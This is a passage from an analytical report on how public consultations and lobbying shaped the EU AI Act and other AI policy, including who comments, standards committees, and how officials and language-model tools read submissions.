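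They had a better chance afterwards. Replies on a ban were mixed, but a large majority wanted new rules, and in September 2020 the Commission still said that "nothing is excluded". If that was sincere, *c* was well above zero while officials were analysing the replies. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark were also pressing the Commission, arguing that public security could justify facial recognition under strict legal conditions.

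Shortly before the proposal, 40 members of the European Parliament called for a ban, but the Commission chose a prohibition with exceptions. According to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*, police could identify people in real time only for purposes such as preventing terrorist attacks or finding missing children.

Parliament wanted to go further, and in October 2021 it voted by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution calling for a ban on police use of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance. Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* reports that an attempt to delete the passage had failed by 403 votes to 259. Parliament's 2023 negotiating position on the Act would have banned all live identification in public places and most identification from recordings, according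 to an EDRi statement carried by EUbusiness. EDRi credited members with having "listened to evidence".

Parliament gave up the ban in negotiations with the governments. The adopted Act prohibits live identification by police in public places but keeps exceptions for serious crime, terrorism and missing people, and it classifies identification from recordings as high-risk. These rules are much closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than to Parliament's position.

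The consultation may therefore have helped move facial recognition from the high-risk list to the prohibited list. The exceptions are due more to governments, which wanted them and had to agree to the Act. Whether the exceptions were right depends mostly on how much surveillance to accept in exchange for security. Facts such as how often the systems misidentify people matter, but commenters could not have settled the question by finding a mistake in the draft.

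### General-purpose models

The dispute over general-purpose models developed differently because the 2020 questionnaire did not mention them. The 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use. A model that can draft a poem or help screen job applicants has no single intended use, so its developer's obligations under the proposal were unclear.

Members of Parliament were already debating the gap in the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte*, a critical account of technology companies' lobbying from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The dispute became central to the negotiations after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Shortly after the release, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission.

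In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act suggested treating any system that produces complex text without human oversight as high-risk. By June, Parliament had replaced this with separate duties for developers of "foundation models", which others can adapt to many uses. The change followed intense lobbying by companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory treats it as a success for them. It may also have corrected an error. Axel Voss, a conservative member, had objected that the March proposal would classify as high-risk many activities that were not risky at all. If the aim was to regulate according to risk, that was a serious flaw, and fixing it would have pleased the companies whether or not they had lobbied.

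The companies had access. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to mid-October, and two-thirds were with companies or trade associations. Of 97 meetings with senior Commission officials, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. Meta gave governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working papers, with its preferred wording in the column where the agreed text would go. Microsoft commented on a plan for a special tier of rules in a position paper dated 13 October, four days before the plan became public.

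The number of meetings does not show what the companies gained from them. *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023 before the final deal, concluded that the companies had largely prevented much-needed requirements. The adopted Act does not fully support that conclusion.

| What companies asked for | What the adopted Act does |
|---|---|
| Google: no special tier for advanced models | Creates one for models that pose "systemic risk" |
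| Microsoft: duties only for the most capable models | Gives some duties to developers of other models too, with exemptions for open-source ones |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure of copyrighted training material | Requires a public summary of the training content |
| Microsoft: transparency only for images, audio and video | Also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI |
| Microsoft: no references to independent experts | Requires testing of the top tier, but not by independent experts |

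The companies lost several of these arguments, though their lobbying may have lightened the duties they were left with. They also had allies in government. France wanted to protect its start-up Mistral AI, and Germany had hopes for Aleph Alpha. In November 2023 the two countries and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The parties reached a deal in December.

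Events made the issue urgent, and lobbying and bargaining then shaped the rules. The early consultations could contribute little to the rules on general-purpose AI models because they took place before those rules were drafted. The Commission could have run a new open consultation when the subject changed, but negotiations between the EU's institutions are largely private. A small company could have pointed out a flaw in the October plan only if it had heard about the plan. The Act then left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave outsiders another chance to comment.

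### Amending the Act in a hurry

Once the Act was in force, the Commission began amending it through the Digital Omnibus. Its call for evidence lasted four weeks, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, less than a quarter of the time allowed for comments on the White Paper. The Commission published its proposals on 19 November.

The original Act took longer to prepare than the Omnibus. In its impact assessment, the European Commission described two years of analysis and discussion with businesses, researchers, campaigners, governments and citizens. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, received a draft in February 2021 and let the responsible department proceed on condition that it took the board's recommendations into account. For the Omnibus, the Commission published a staff working document but no full impact assessment. Digital rights groups objected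 to the haste and the missing assessment. The Commission justified this by saying the amendments were targeted and technical.

That defence is reasonable for clearing up an ambiguity, but weaker for postponing the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. Meanwhile, people who apply for jobs or loans go without protections they were due to receive under the Act. An impact assessment would have had to weigh this against companies' savings, and critics could then have checked the figures.

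A short consultation can still bring in useful information when the problems are well known. Companies had complained about the high-risk rules for years, so *d* was probably close to 1 for their main objections. If Raposo is right that the amendments only delay the rules, lawmakers knew about the errors but left them in place and gave everyone more time to comply.

The package that Parliament adopted in June 2026 also contained the Act's ninth ban, on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Five years earlier, Access Now had asked for a way to update the list of banned practices. The final Act requires the Commission to review the list every year but does not let it add practices, so the new ban needed an amending law.

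## Who takes part and what they know

Companies had complained about the AI Act's high-risk rules for so long that lawmakers could hardly have missed their main objections. Many errors don't have such persistent critics. Some are visible only to a few engineers inside one company, and others only to people who have never heard of the consultation. For errors like these, the chance that someone reports the problem (*d*) depends more on who comments than on how many people do.

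### Three kinds of knowledge

Suppose a draft rule aims to protect job applicants from unfair rejection by software that ranks them. Developers must store the software's explanation of each ranking, employers must check that the software rejects men and women at similar rates, and rejected applicants get 14 days to appeal. Each requirement contains an error, and different people can spot each error.

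The developer's engineers know from internal tests that the explanations have little to do with how the software ranks people. Unpublished technical facts can reveal errors of this kind, where a rule assumes a product does something it doesn't. Secrecy keeps these facts out of consultations. The company may worry that rivals, customers or a court will read its submission, and its engineers usually can't make their own without permission. Like the biased advisers discussed earlier, the company may also be content with the error, since storing useless explanations is cheap.

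A researcher who has studied such software knows that it can reject men and women equally often and still turn away nearly every woman over 50. Research findings are useful for exposing a false general claim, or a test that doesn't measure what the drafter cares about. The main obstacle is that the researcher has to spend days on the draft, probably unpaid, and her university may not count the submission as work.

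People affected by a rule can draw on their experience to show how it will fail in everyday use. For example, someone who has applied for dozens of jobs knows that employers rarely mention their hiring software, so most applicants wouldn't realise they had anything to appeal against. But affected people are also the least likely to hear about a consultation, and those who do may not think the government wants to hear about their experience.

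### Who answers an open call

Aaronson and Moreno sorted the replies to the Australian, American and Colombian consultations by type of respondent. The Australian figures cover the 447 of 510 submissions that the government published.

| Respondents | Australia (447) | United States (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
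| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Charities and campaign groups | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Public bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The Colombian column isn't directly comparable with the others because Colombia's form asked people about themselves, including which sector they worked in. A professor writing on her own behalf probably counted as academia there and as an individual in the United States. But the Colombian replies came from a narrow group, since nearly 80 per cent of respondents listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise.

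How each government sought replies helps explain who sent them. The American agency, the NTIA, announced its consultation in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gave people five weeks to reply. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that the agency mostly heard from people who already had a stake in whether AI models should be open. About a third of the individuals who replied were anonymous, and they strongly favoured open models. A few of them gave a profession, such as "artist" or "systems engineer", but a drafter can't tell much about what an anonymous commenter is in a position to know.

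Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call, so anyone who wanted to check the text for mistakes had to look for it first. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry's social media post appeared five days before the deadline.

Australia took comments for two months and held 12 live events. Besides the virtual town hall, there were roundtables with 204 participants, and ministers joined three of these roundtables. The government did not say who attended, so outsiders can't tell whether the events reached new kinds of people. Australia received the most submissions of the three countries despite having the smallest population, but outreach may not be the only reason. During the consultation, a public inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an algorithm to demand repayment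 of welfare benefits. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment. If so, some of the public had learned about the risks of automated decisions from experience.

Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the low turnout, which was far below 1 per cent of the population in each country. Low turnout matters if a consultation is supposed to represent the public, but a single rejected applicant can report the flaw in the appeal clause.

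The governments also differed in what they did with the replies. In its interim response, Australia answered points from the software company Salesforce, the country's insurance association and an anonymous individual, so even an unknown commenter could reach officials. In the United States, the head of the NTIA told an audience on 21 March 2024, six days before the consultation closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns" raised in it. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's final report mentions the request for comments but does not show how the comments influenced the report.

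### Ten thousand letters to the White House

Individuals made up an even larger share of respondents in early 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The think tank IFP counted 10,068 submissions, 93 per cent of them from individuals. About 40 per cent of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and over 90 per cent of their submissions were extremely short. The other 755 or so came from companies, nonprofits, professional associations and other organisations, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

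In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to identify the topics each group wrote about and compared them with the topics in the finished plan. Individuals were strongly concerned about how AI would affect their lives, while the other groups wrote more about its development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' concerns.

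The president had asked for a plan to promote American leadership in AI before anyone commented, and such a plan would discuss development and security even if officials had read none of the comments. Its focus on those topics therefore doesn't show that the White House listened to companies and ignored citizens. Shared topics also don't show agreement, and the same is true of the themes that Lake traced through the EU's consultations.

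The results also don't show who reported errors. The White House had not published a draft, so commenters could only correct what they guessed officials believed. A short letter from someone worried about losing her job expresses a view that the government ought to weigh, but it may not correct anything officials had got wrong. If it does, counting the topics that comments mention won't show that correction.

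### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues counted the sources that commenters cited in their 40 American consultations, a more direct measure of what commenters contributed. The researchers kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. Most of those they dropped were shorter than two pages, and individuals had written at least 8,327 of these. They also excluded near-identical letters from organised campaigns.

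A language model then extracted the citations, whether they were links, footnotes or entries in a reference list. To check it, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. The model found 90 per cent of the sentences that cited something, and 82 per cent of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

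| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited every type of source more often. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

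Of the 779 organisations examined, 56 per cent cited their own material at least once. Businesses did not stand out, although the researchers had also expected them to rely heavily on their own material, as food companies had done in public health consultations. A group of 38 organisations made 55 per cent of all the self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A drafter who sees the same finding in several submissions should therefore check whether it comes from one organisation that comments often.

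Figures from Tran and colleagues show that universities referred to their own research most often, although at one point they write that businesses do. About 40 per cent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. Preprints are common in AI research and made up 42 per cent of all research articles commenters cited.

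Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They also describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers" who widen officials' choices, and businesses as advocates who narrow them. The data don't support that contrast well. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine why commenters cited their sources, and a campaign group can cite thirty articles that all favour the same policy.

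A more basic limit is that citations are a poor measure of knowledge. They capture research findings best, because researchers are trained to cite. An engineer who writes that her company's explanations don't match its rankings has nothing to cite unless the company has published its tests. Phones enhance whatever they record, and that fact probably got routine photo edits exempted in India, but it doesn't need a citation. Businesses may therefore have supplied less evidence than other groups, or evidence of a kind that Tran and colleagues could not count.

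The method also misses most affected people, because it leaves out short comments and campaign letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two of the letters they removed, one from an artist in animation and one from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both senders complain that AI companies took their work without consent or payment. The letters are nearly identical except for the lines about the sender's job. A template like this makes it easy to complain but doesn't prompt people to add facts that only they know.

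### Seats on the standards committee

Governments can also create committees and either choose the members or let someone else choose them. The EU uses committees for the technical detail of the AI Act. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but leaves the details of how to achieve this to "harmonised standards". Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

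A joint committee called JTC 21 does the drafting. Experts join through national standards bodies, which often charge membership fees, and the committee does not publish a list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* used LinkedIn and other websites to identify 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society.

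The committee's secretariat did not respond when the campaigners asked for a list. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), published before the count, described a special group for widening participation. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded to the campaigners that large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofits.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the experts' backgrounds. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it said there were more than 200 registered experts and acknowledged that most came from industry, which it thought natural for such technical work. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, citing a questionnaire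 that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

Both figures could be roughly right. If the committee had exactly 200 members and everyone on the campaigners' list belonged to it, companies and consultancies could have held between 39 and 68 per cent of the seats, depending on who the missing members were. Consultants looking for clients may be keener than civil servants to mention the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect such a bias. The Commission did not give a response rate for the questionnaire, and some of the "independents" may be consultants whom the campaigners counted with business.

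Even an accurate count of seats would not show how many people review the standards independently. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands, voiced very similar opinions, and then turned out to "have the same line manager". A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. One nonprofit's expert waited nine months for access to the documents.

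Reporting an error is also easier than getting it fixed, because national delegations vote on draft standards, while the groups the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment have no vote. Corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the national AI committee in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands, according to Corporate Europe Observatory figures reported by Euronews (2025).

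The committee has nonetheless caught at least one serious error. Some members wanted to use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirements on quality management. That standard covers risks to the organisation that uses it, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said the international definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The European committee spent over a year on the dispute and decided to go through the standard line by line, departing from it where necessary. The Commission also found the standard unsuitable for this purpose.

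According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition on the international committee, where large technology companies are said to be almost the only participants. The European committee may have noticed the problem because it was working from the AI Act, rather than because its membership was more varied. The international committee was not writing rules for the Act, so a definition that defeats the Act's aim was not an error for its purposes.

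Delays like this one have since led CEN and CENELEC to speed up. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a new drafting group whose texts will still go to the working groups and then to a public enquiry. But if the enquiry's outcome is positive, the organisations will skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A commenter could therefore report an error in time and still see it in the published standard.

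Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises this. The European Ombudsman (2026) lists the case as decided on 25 November, with no maladministration found. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so its outcome does not establish how many seats industry holds.

### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The Act also created an Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The Commission must choose the Forum's members from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and academia, and balance commercial with non-commercial interests. The EU's standards organisations and its agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats.

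The Forum first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two-year terms, as the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, for the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, for the commercial side.

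This arrangement should help the Forum's advice look legitimate, because people in the hearing experiments strongly preferred balanced invitations. The members' categories are only a rough guide to what they know. An academic who audits hiring software and a campaigner who has never seen any both count as non-commercial. A small company that buys AI models also knows different things from the company that trains them.

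The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, presented possible subjects for advice in November, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups. If officials continue to set the agenda, the Forum will have some weaknesses of a targeted questionnaire, because members may never discuss an error that officials don't suspect. But members will meet repeatedly, so they can raise the same problem again, which questionnaire respondents can't do. The Forum has met only twice, so it is too early to say whether its members will do this.

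### Paying and inviting the missing people

Cost is the easiest obstacle for a government to remove. The EU pays four organisations to take part in standards work on behalf of groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. The European Commission reported their average annual funding to the Ombudsman, and that funding covers all kinds of standards, not just AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average annual EU grants | Part in the AI standards |
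|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and joins technical discussions |

The money evidently helps organisations attend, but the cases of ETUC and ECOS show that a larger grant doesn't guarantee a larger role. ECOS may have more important standards to work on elsewhere. The Commission reports that funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and that the groups' technical work has increased. It also says the funding followed a rising workload from new laws, so the figures don't show that grants caused the extra participation. The figures also don't measure how many errors the groups found. The groups still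 complain about the length and cost of the process, and about a lack of skills.

Payment won't help people who don't know the consultation exists. Aaronson and Moreno recommend advertising calls widely, with help from celebrities and other trusted voices. But advertising may be an inefficient way to find people with rare knowledge. In the example of the appeal clause, suppose each rejected applicant who reads the draft has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the flaw, and an open call reaches two of them. Then *d* is 1 − 0.9^2, or 0.19. Doubling the number of respondents without changing the mix raises it to 0.34. Recruiting 20 rejected applicants through job centres raises it to 0.88.

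There is little evidence on how well such invitations work. Colombia's ministry specifically invited public bodies, and 8 of its 73 replies came from people in the public sector, while the American consultation received none from government bodies. But the two countries classified respondents differently, and the numbers are tiny. The trade unions that lead the European committee's inclusiveness work try to recruit people through ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It went to more than 250 people, but the size of the mailing list doesn't show how many of them joined.

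Secrecy is harder to overcome. Australia let people submit comments in confidence, which might persuade a company to share test results it wouldn't publish. But rivals and researchers can't challenge evidence they haven't seen, so officials have to judge it alone. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking independent specialists to examine the results under a confidentiality agreement.

Governments can also ask people to test a draft. The AI Act will require certain organisations to assess how high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template for these assessments. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and organisations that will have to use the template could volunteer to test it until 4 December 2026. A hospital that tries to complete the form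 may discover that only the software's developer can answer one of the questions, a problem the hospital's lawyers might have missed when reading the draft. The requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, so the Commission has time to fix what the testers find. Patients could notice different gaps, such as a harm the form omits, but the Commission invited only the organisations that will fill in the form to test it.

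## How submissions are read and answered

If a hospital tries out the draft assessment form and finds a question it can't answer, that finding still has to reach the officials revising the form. In the four-condition model, *r* is the chance that it reaches them, and many things can reduce that chance. The questionnaire may leave no room for the point, whoever summarises the replies may drop it, or it may arrive after the officials have settled on a text.

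### Eight weeks and 383 replies

The European Commission's first consultation on how to apply the AI Act ran for four weeks, from 13 November to 11 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. The Commission used it for two sets of guidelines, one on what counts as an AI system and one on the banned practices. In the consultation document, the Commission noted that the Act had already set the legal concepts, and asked for practical examples to help make the guidelines clearer.

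CEPS, a Brussels think tank, prepared its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) under contract for the Commission. The questionnaire had 88 questions, the first 21 of which only asked respondents about themselves. The report's counts add up to 383 replies. Industry organisations, AI providers and organisations that use AI sent 47.2 per cent of them, and citizens sent 5.74 per cent, which is about 22 people. Belgium produced 58 replies and France only 39, presumably because many trade associations and campaign groups have offices in Brussels.

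The Commission published the guidelines on banned practices on 4 February 2025, 55 days after the consultation closed, and those on the definition two days later. The 55 days included 38 weekdays, counting Christmas and New Year's Day, which works out to about ten replies per weekday. If each reply took an hour and a half to read and take notes on, five officials reading for five hours a day would have needed 23 days. The Commission could therefore have read every reply, which is not the case for many open calls.

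But the Commission's officials also had to write the guidelines and consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board. The guidelines on banned practices alone run to "well over 100 pages", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Officials almost certainly began drafting before the replies came in. If so, a commenter who disagreed with something in the draft was arguing against existing text that no outsider had seen.

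### What the summary passed on

The Commission published CEPS's analysis only in May 2025, three months after the guidelines. That doesn't prove that the drafters worked without it. CEPS recommends that the AI Office "prioritise developing detailed guidelines", which would be odd advice to write after the guidelines had come out, so officials may have had a version of the analysis in the winter. They also had other sources. According to IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the Commission drew on feedback from outside the consultation too. (The same notice describes the industry's 47.2 per cent as a majority, a small example of how findings change as people pass them on.)

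A drafter who relied on the analysis would have learned which subjects worried people. Respondents rated how important it was to clarify each element of the Act's definition, from 1 (least) to 10 (most). The table compares some of those ratings with the space that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gave each element.

| Element of the definition | Respondents who gave it 1 | Respondents who gave it 10 | Paragraphs in the guidelines |
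|---|---|---|---|
| The system "infers" how to generate outputs | 32 | 142 | 26 |
| It "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment | 48 | 111 | 2 |
| It has explicit or implicit objectives | 69 | 46 | 2 |
| It produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | 80 | 43 | 8 |
| It is machine-based | 125 | 37 | 3 |

The Commission gave by far the most space to the ability to infer, the element that respondents found least clear. It would probably have done so anyway, since the Act's preamble describes this ability as a key characteristic of AI systems.

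The analysis is much less useful for finding out what was wrong and why. CEPS reports the written answers in phrases such as "many respondents" and "several respondents", without saying how many or who they were. A drafter could learn that people often named logistic regression as something the Act should not cover, but not whether ten or a hundred did, or whether they were banks or statisticians. To judge whether an objection is right, someone has to go back to the original reply for the objector's evidence.

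CEPS did preserve disagreement among respondents. It reports that some feared the opposite problem, that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to escape the rules.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating how likely an event is, such as a borrower failing to repay. The software uses past loans to calculate how much weight to give income, existing debts and other factors, then applies the same weights to every new applicant. A bank that uses such a model to decide who gets a loan faces the AI Act's high-risk duties only if the model counts as AI.

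Many respondents asked for an exclusion, arguing that these models are deterministic and don't adapt or learn once in use. In the guidelines, the Commission placed systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression" outside the definition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, reported that day that the Commission had excluded logistic regression at the request of the financial sector, particularly banks.

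A day later the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same paragraph. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusion covers logistic regression only where it helps to optimise something, so a model deciding who gets public benefits would still count as AI. ICCL also found that the Commission's guidelines contradict the Act's preamble, in which lawmakers wrote that a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission wrote that these methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

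It is unclear whether the exclusion corrected an error. The preamble states that the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems", so a reading that covered every regression might defeat lawmakers' aim, and a commenter who pointed this out would be reporting an error. But the Commission could not give the commenters' reason for the exclusion, because elsewhere in the guidelines it decided that a system can be AI without adapting after deployment. Instead it suggested that long-established use is a sign that a method is only basic data processing. ICCL called this reasoning "bizarre", and it is hard to see why a model's age should affect whether it infers.

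When a drafter grants a request but not for the reason the commenters gave, the change is more likely to be a concession. The evidence here is only a poor explanation and one journalist's sentence about who had asked, so the fairest label is "unclear". But the guidelines do contain an error by the definition used here, because two informed readers disagreed within a day about whether a very common method was covered, and the guidelines were meant to settle such questions.

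The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines in February but did not formally adopt them until 29 July, so it had time to fix the sentences that ICCL had quoted and criticised in February. Those sentences are still in the July text. Without internal records, outsiders can't tell whether officials missed ICCL's objection, rejected it or regarded the text as closed.

### Systems that stop learning

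The Commission did answer the commenters' own argument that software which stops learning once it is in use should not count as AI. Under the Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Commission explained in the guidelines that "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system can count as AI even if it never changes after release.

This is a good reply, and it would have been hard to give another. Guidelines can't amend the Act, so *c* was close to zero for anyone who wanted adaptiveness to be compulsory. People who only wanted to know whether it was compulsory got an answer. If their questions prompted the explanation, it counts as a correction because it removed an ambiguity. But the Commission may equally have planned to explain the word before anyone asked.

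Neither group could tell from the guidelines that anyone had raised the matter. The Commission mentions the consultation once, to say that the guidelines take its outcome into account.

### A slower second attempt

The Commission's next consultation, on which AI systems count as high-risk, ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025. Del Pozzo Schneider and Pandit (2025), in *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation*, complained of an "extremely short character limit". They had concentrated on the rules for education, which they knew well, and later published a longer version of their answers on their website to preserve what they had meant. An official who read only their submission would have missed part of the argument.

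A limit like this makes it easier to read every submission, so it may increase the chance that at least one point from each respondent reaches the drafter. But it most hinders the error reports that are hardest to verify. A commenter can report a wrong cross-reference in one line, but needs more room to show that a test for high-risk systems in schools contradicts data protection law.

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing the guidelines. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a senior official, Renate Nikolay, had warned a week earlier that they might be late because they needed to provide legal certainty. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published a draft on 19 May, ten months after the consultation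 closed.

The Commission then asked for comments on the draft, which it had not done for the earlier guidelines. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* gives a deadline of 23 June, but by mid-June the law firm Osborne Clarke was telling its clients the deadline was 23 July, so the Commission seems to have extended it by a month.

The draft gave commenters something definite to dispute. Under the Act, AI built into a regulated product can be high-risk if the product has to undergo a "third-party conformity assessment", a check by an outside body. Many manufacturers are allowed to check their own products and had assumed their AI was therefore exempt. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the Commission takes a wider view and asks whether the product faces "enhanced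 regulatory scrutiny", which can include a manufacturer's own check if the manufacturer has to apply harmonised standards. Osborne Clarke thinks this brings in more products than a plain reading of the Act would.

A manufacturer could not have objected to this interpretation in 2025, because it did not know the Commission would adopt it. In 2026 it could quote the passage and explain why it thought the Commission had misread the Act. Anyone can also compare the draft with the final version, which is impossible for the guidelines of February 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) again describes the first round's contribution only by stating that the Commission took it into account.

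When the draft came out, the Commission had no formal timetable for adopting the final version, but it planned to adopt it before the rules applied. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed those rules, so the Commission has more time to read the second round of comments.

### Reading by machine

Several thousand replies are much harder to handle than a manageable few hundred. Between July and October 2025, the Commission received 4,325 responses to a call for evidence on its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law covering practices such as addictive design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used these responses to test a system that reads submissions with a language model and links each result to the words it came from.

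Most responses were short texts typed into a web form, which went to the model whole. The researchers had to convert the attached PDFs into text first. They removed headers, footers and garbled pages, divided the rest into paragraphs and scored each paragraph to decide whether the model should see it:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and a paragraph normally needs a score of 0.50 to pass. The model then lists the topics in each paragraph, using seven labels the researchers chose in advance or, if none fits, a new one. For every topic it must copy at least one passage word for word. If a dashboard shows that business associations discussed a subject, an official can click through to the passages and read each one in its original paragraph, whereas a reader can't trace CEPS's "many respondents" back to the original text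 in this way.

The system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 supporting quotations. When Bertaglia and colleagues compared the quotations with the source paragraphs, allowing for small differences, 99.1 per cent matched. Nearly 190 did not match, and some of those may be fabricated.

The 99.1 per cent figure measures only whether the quoted words appear in the submission. It doesn't measure whether the model assigned them the right topic or missed anything important, and the researchers leave a systematic evaluation of the topics to future work. The model reported nothing for 33.6 per cent of passages. Many of these may have been signatures and job titles, which it had instructions to ignore, but nobody has measured how many contained a real point.

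Other losses occur before the model starts. If the software reads a two-column page straight across, the text comes out garbled and no later step can repair it. The scoring formula also works badly for tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements. Suppose a lawyer's submission contains the line "Article 6(2): replace 10 with 25". If its length component is 0.3, its share of letters 0.6 and its digit penalty 0.3, it scores 0.33 and may never reach the model, although a fallback rule lets some low-scoring paragraphs through so that short documents aren't left out. Precise corrections to a legal text often look like this, so a system tuned to find substantial prose may discard some of the comments a drafter could use most easily.

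Officials could check for this with little effort, because the system records which paragraphs it skipped. If they read 300 of those paragraphs, chosen at random, and found nothing useful, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all skipped paragraphs were useful, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. In a very large consultation, 1 per cent could still be a lot of paragraphs.

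The larger limitation is that the system, like the topic counts for the White House letters, doesn't separate a practice's supporters from its critics. Sorting by topic helps an official who wants to know what people are worried about, but one looking for errors needs to know which comments contradict the draft and on what evidence. The new labels help with this because they captured concerns outside the seven planned topics, such as payment companies refusing to serve legal businesses, and the researchers reviewed the rarest ones by hand when they merged 1,458 overlapping labels into 224.

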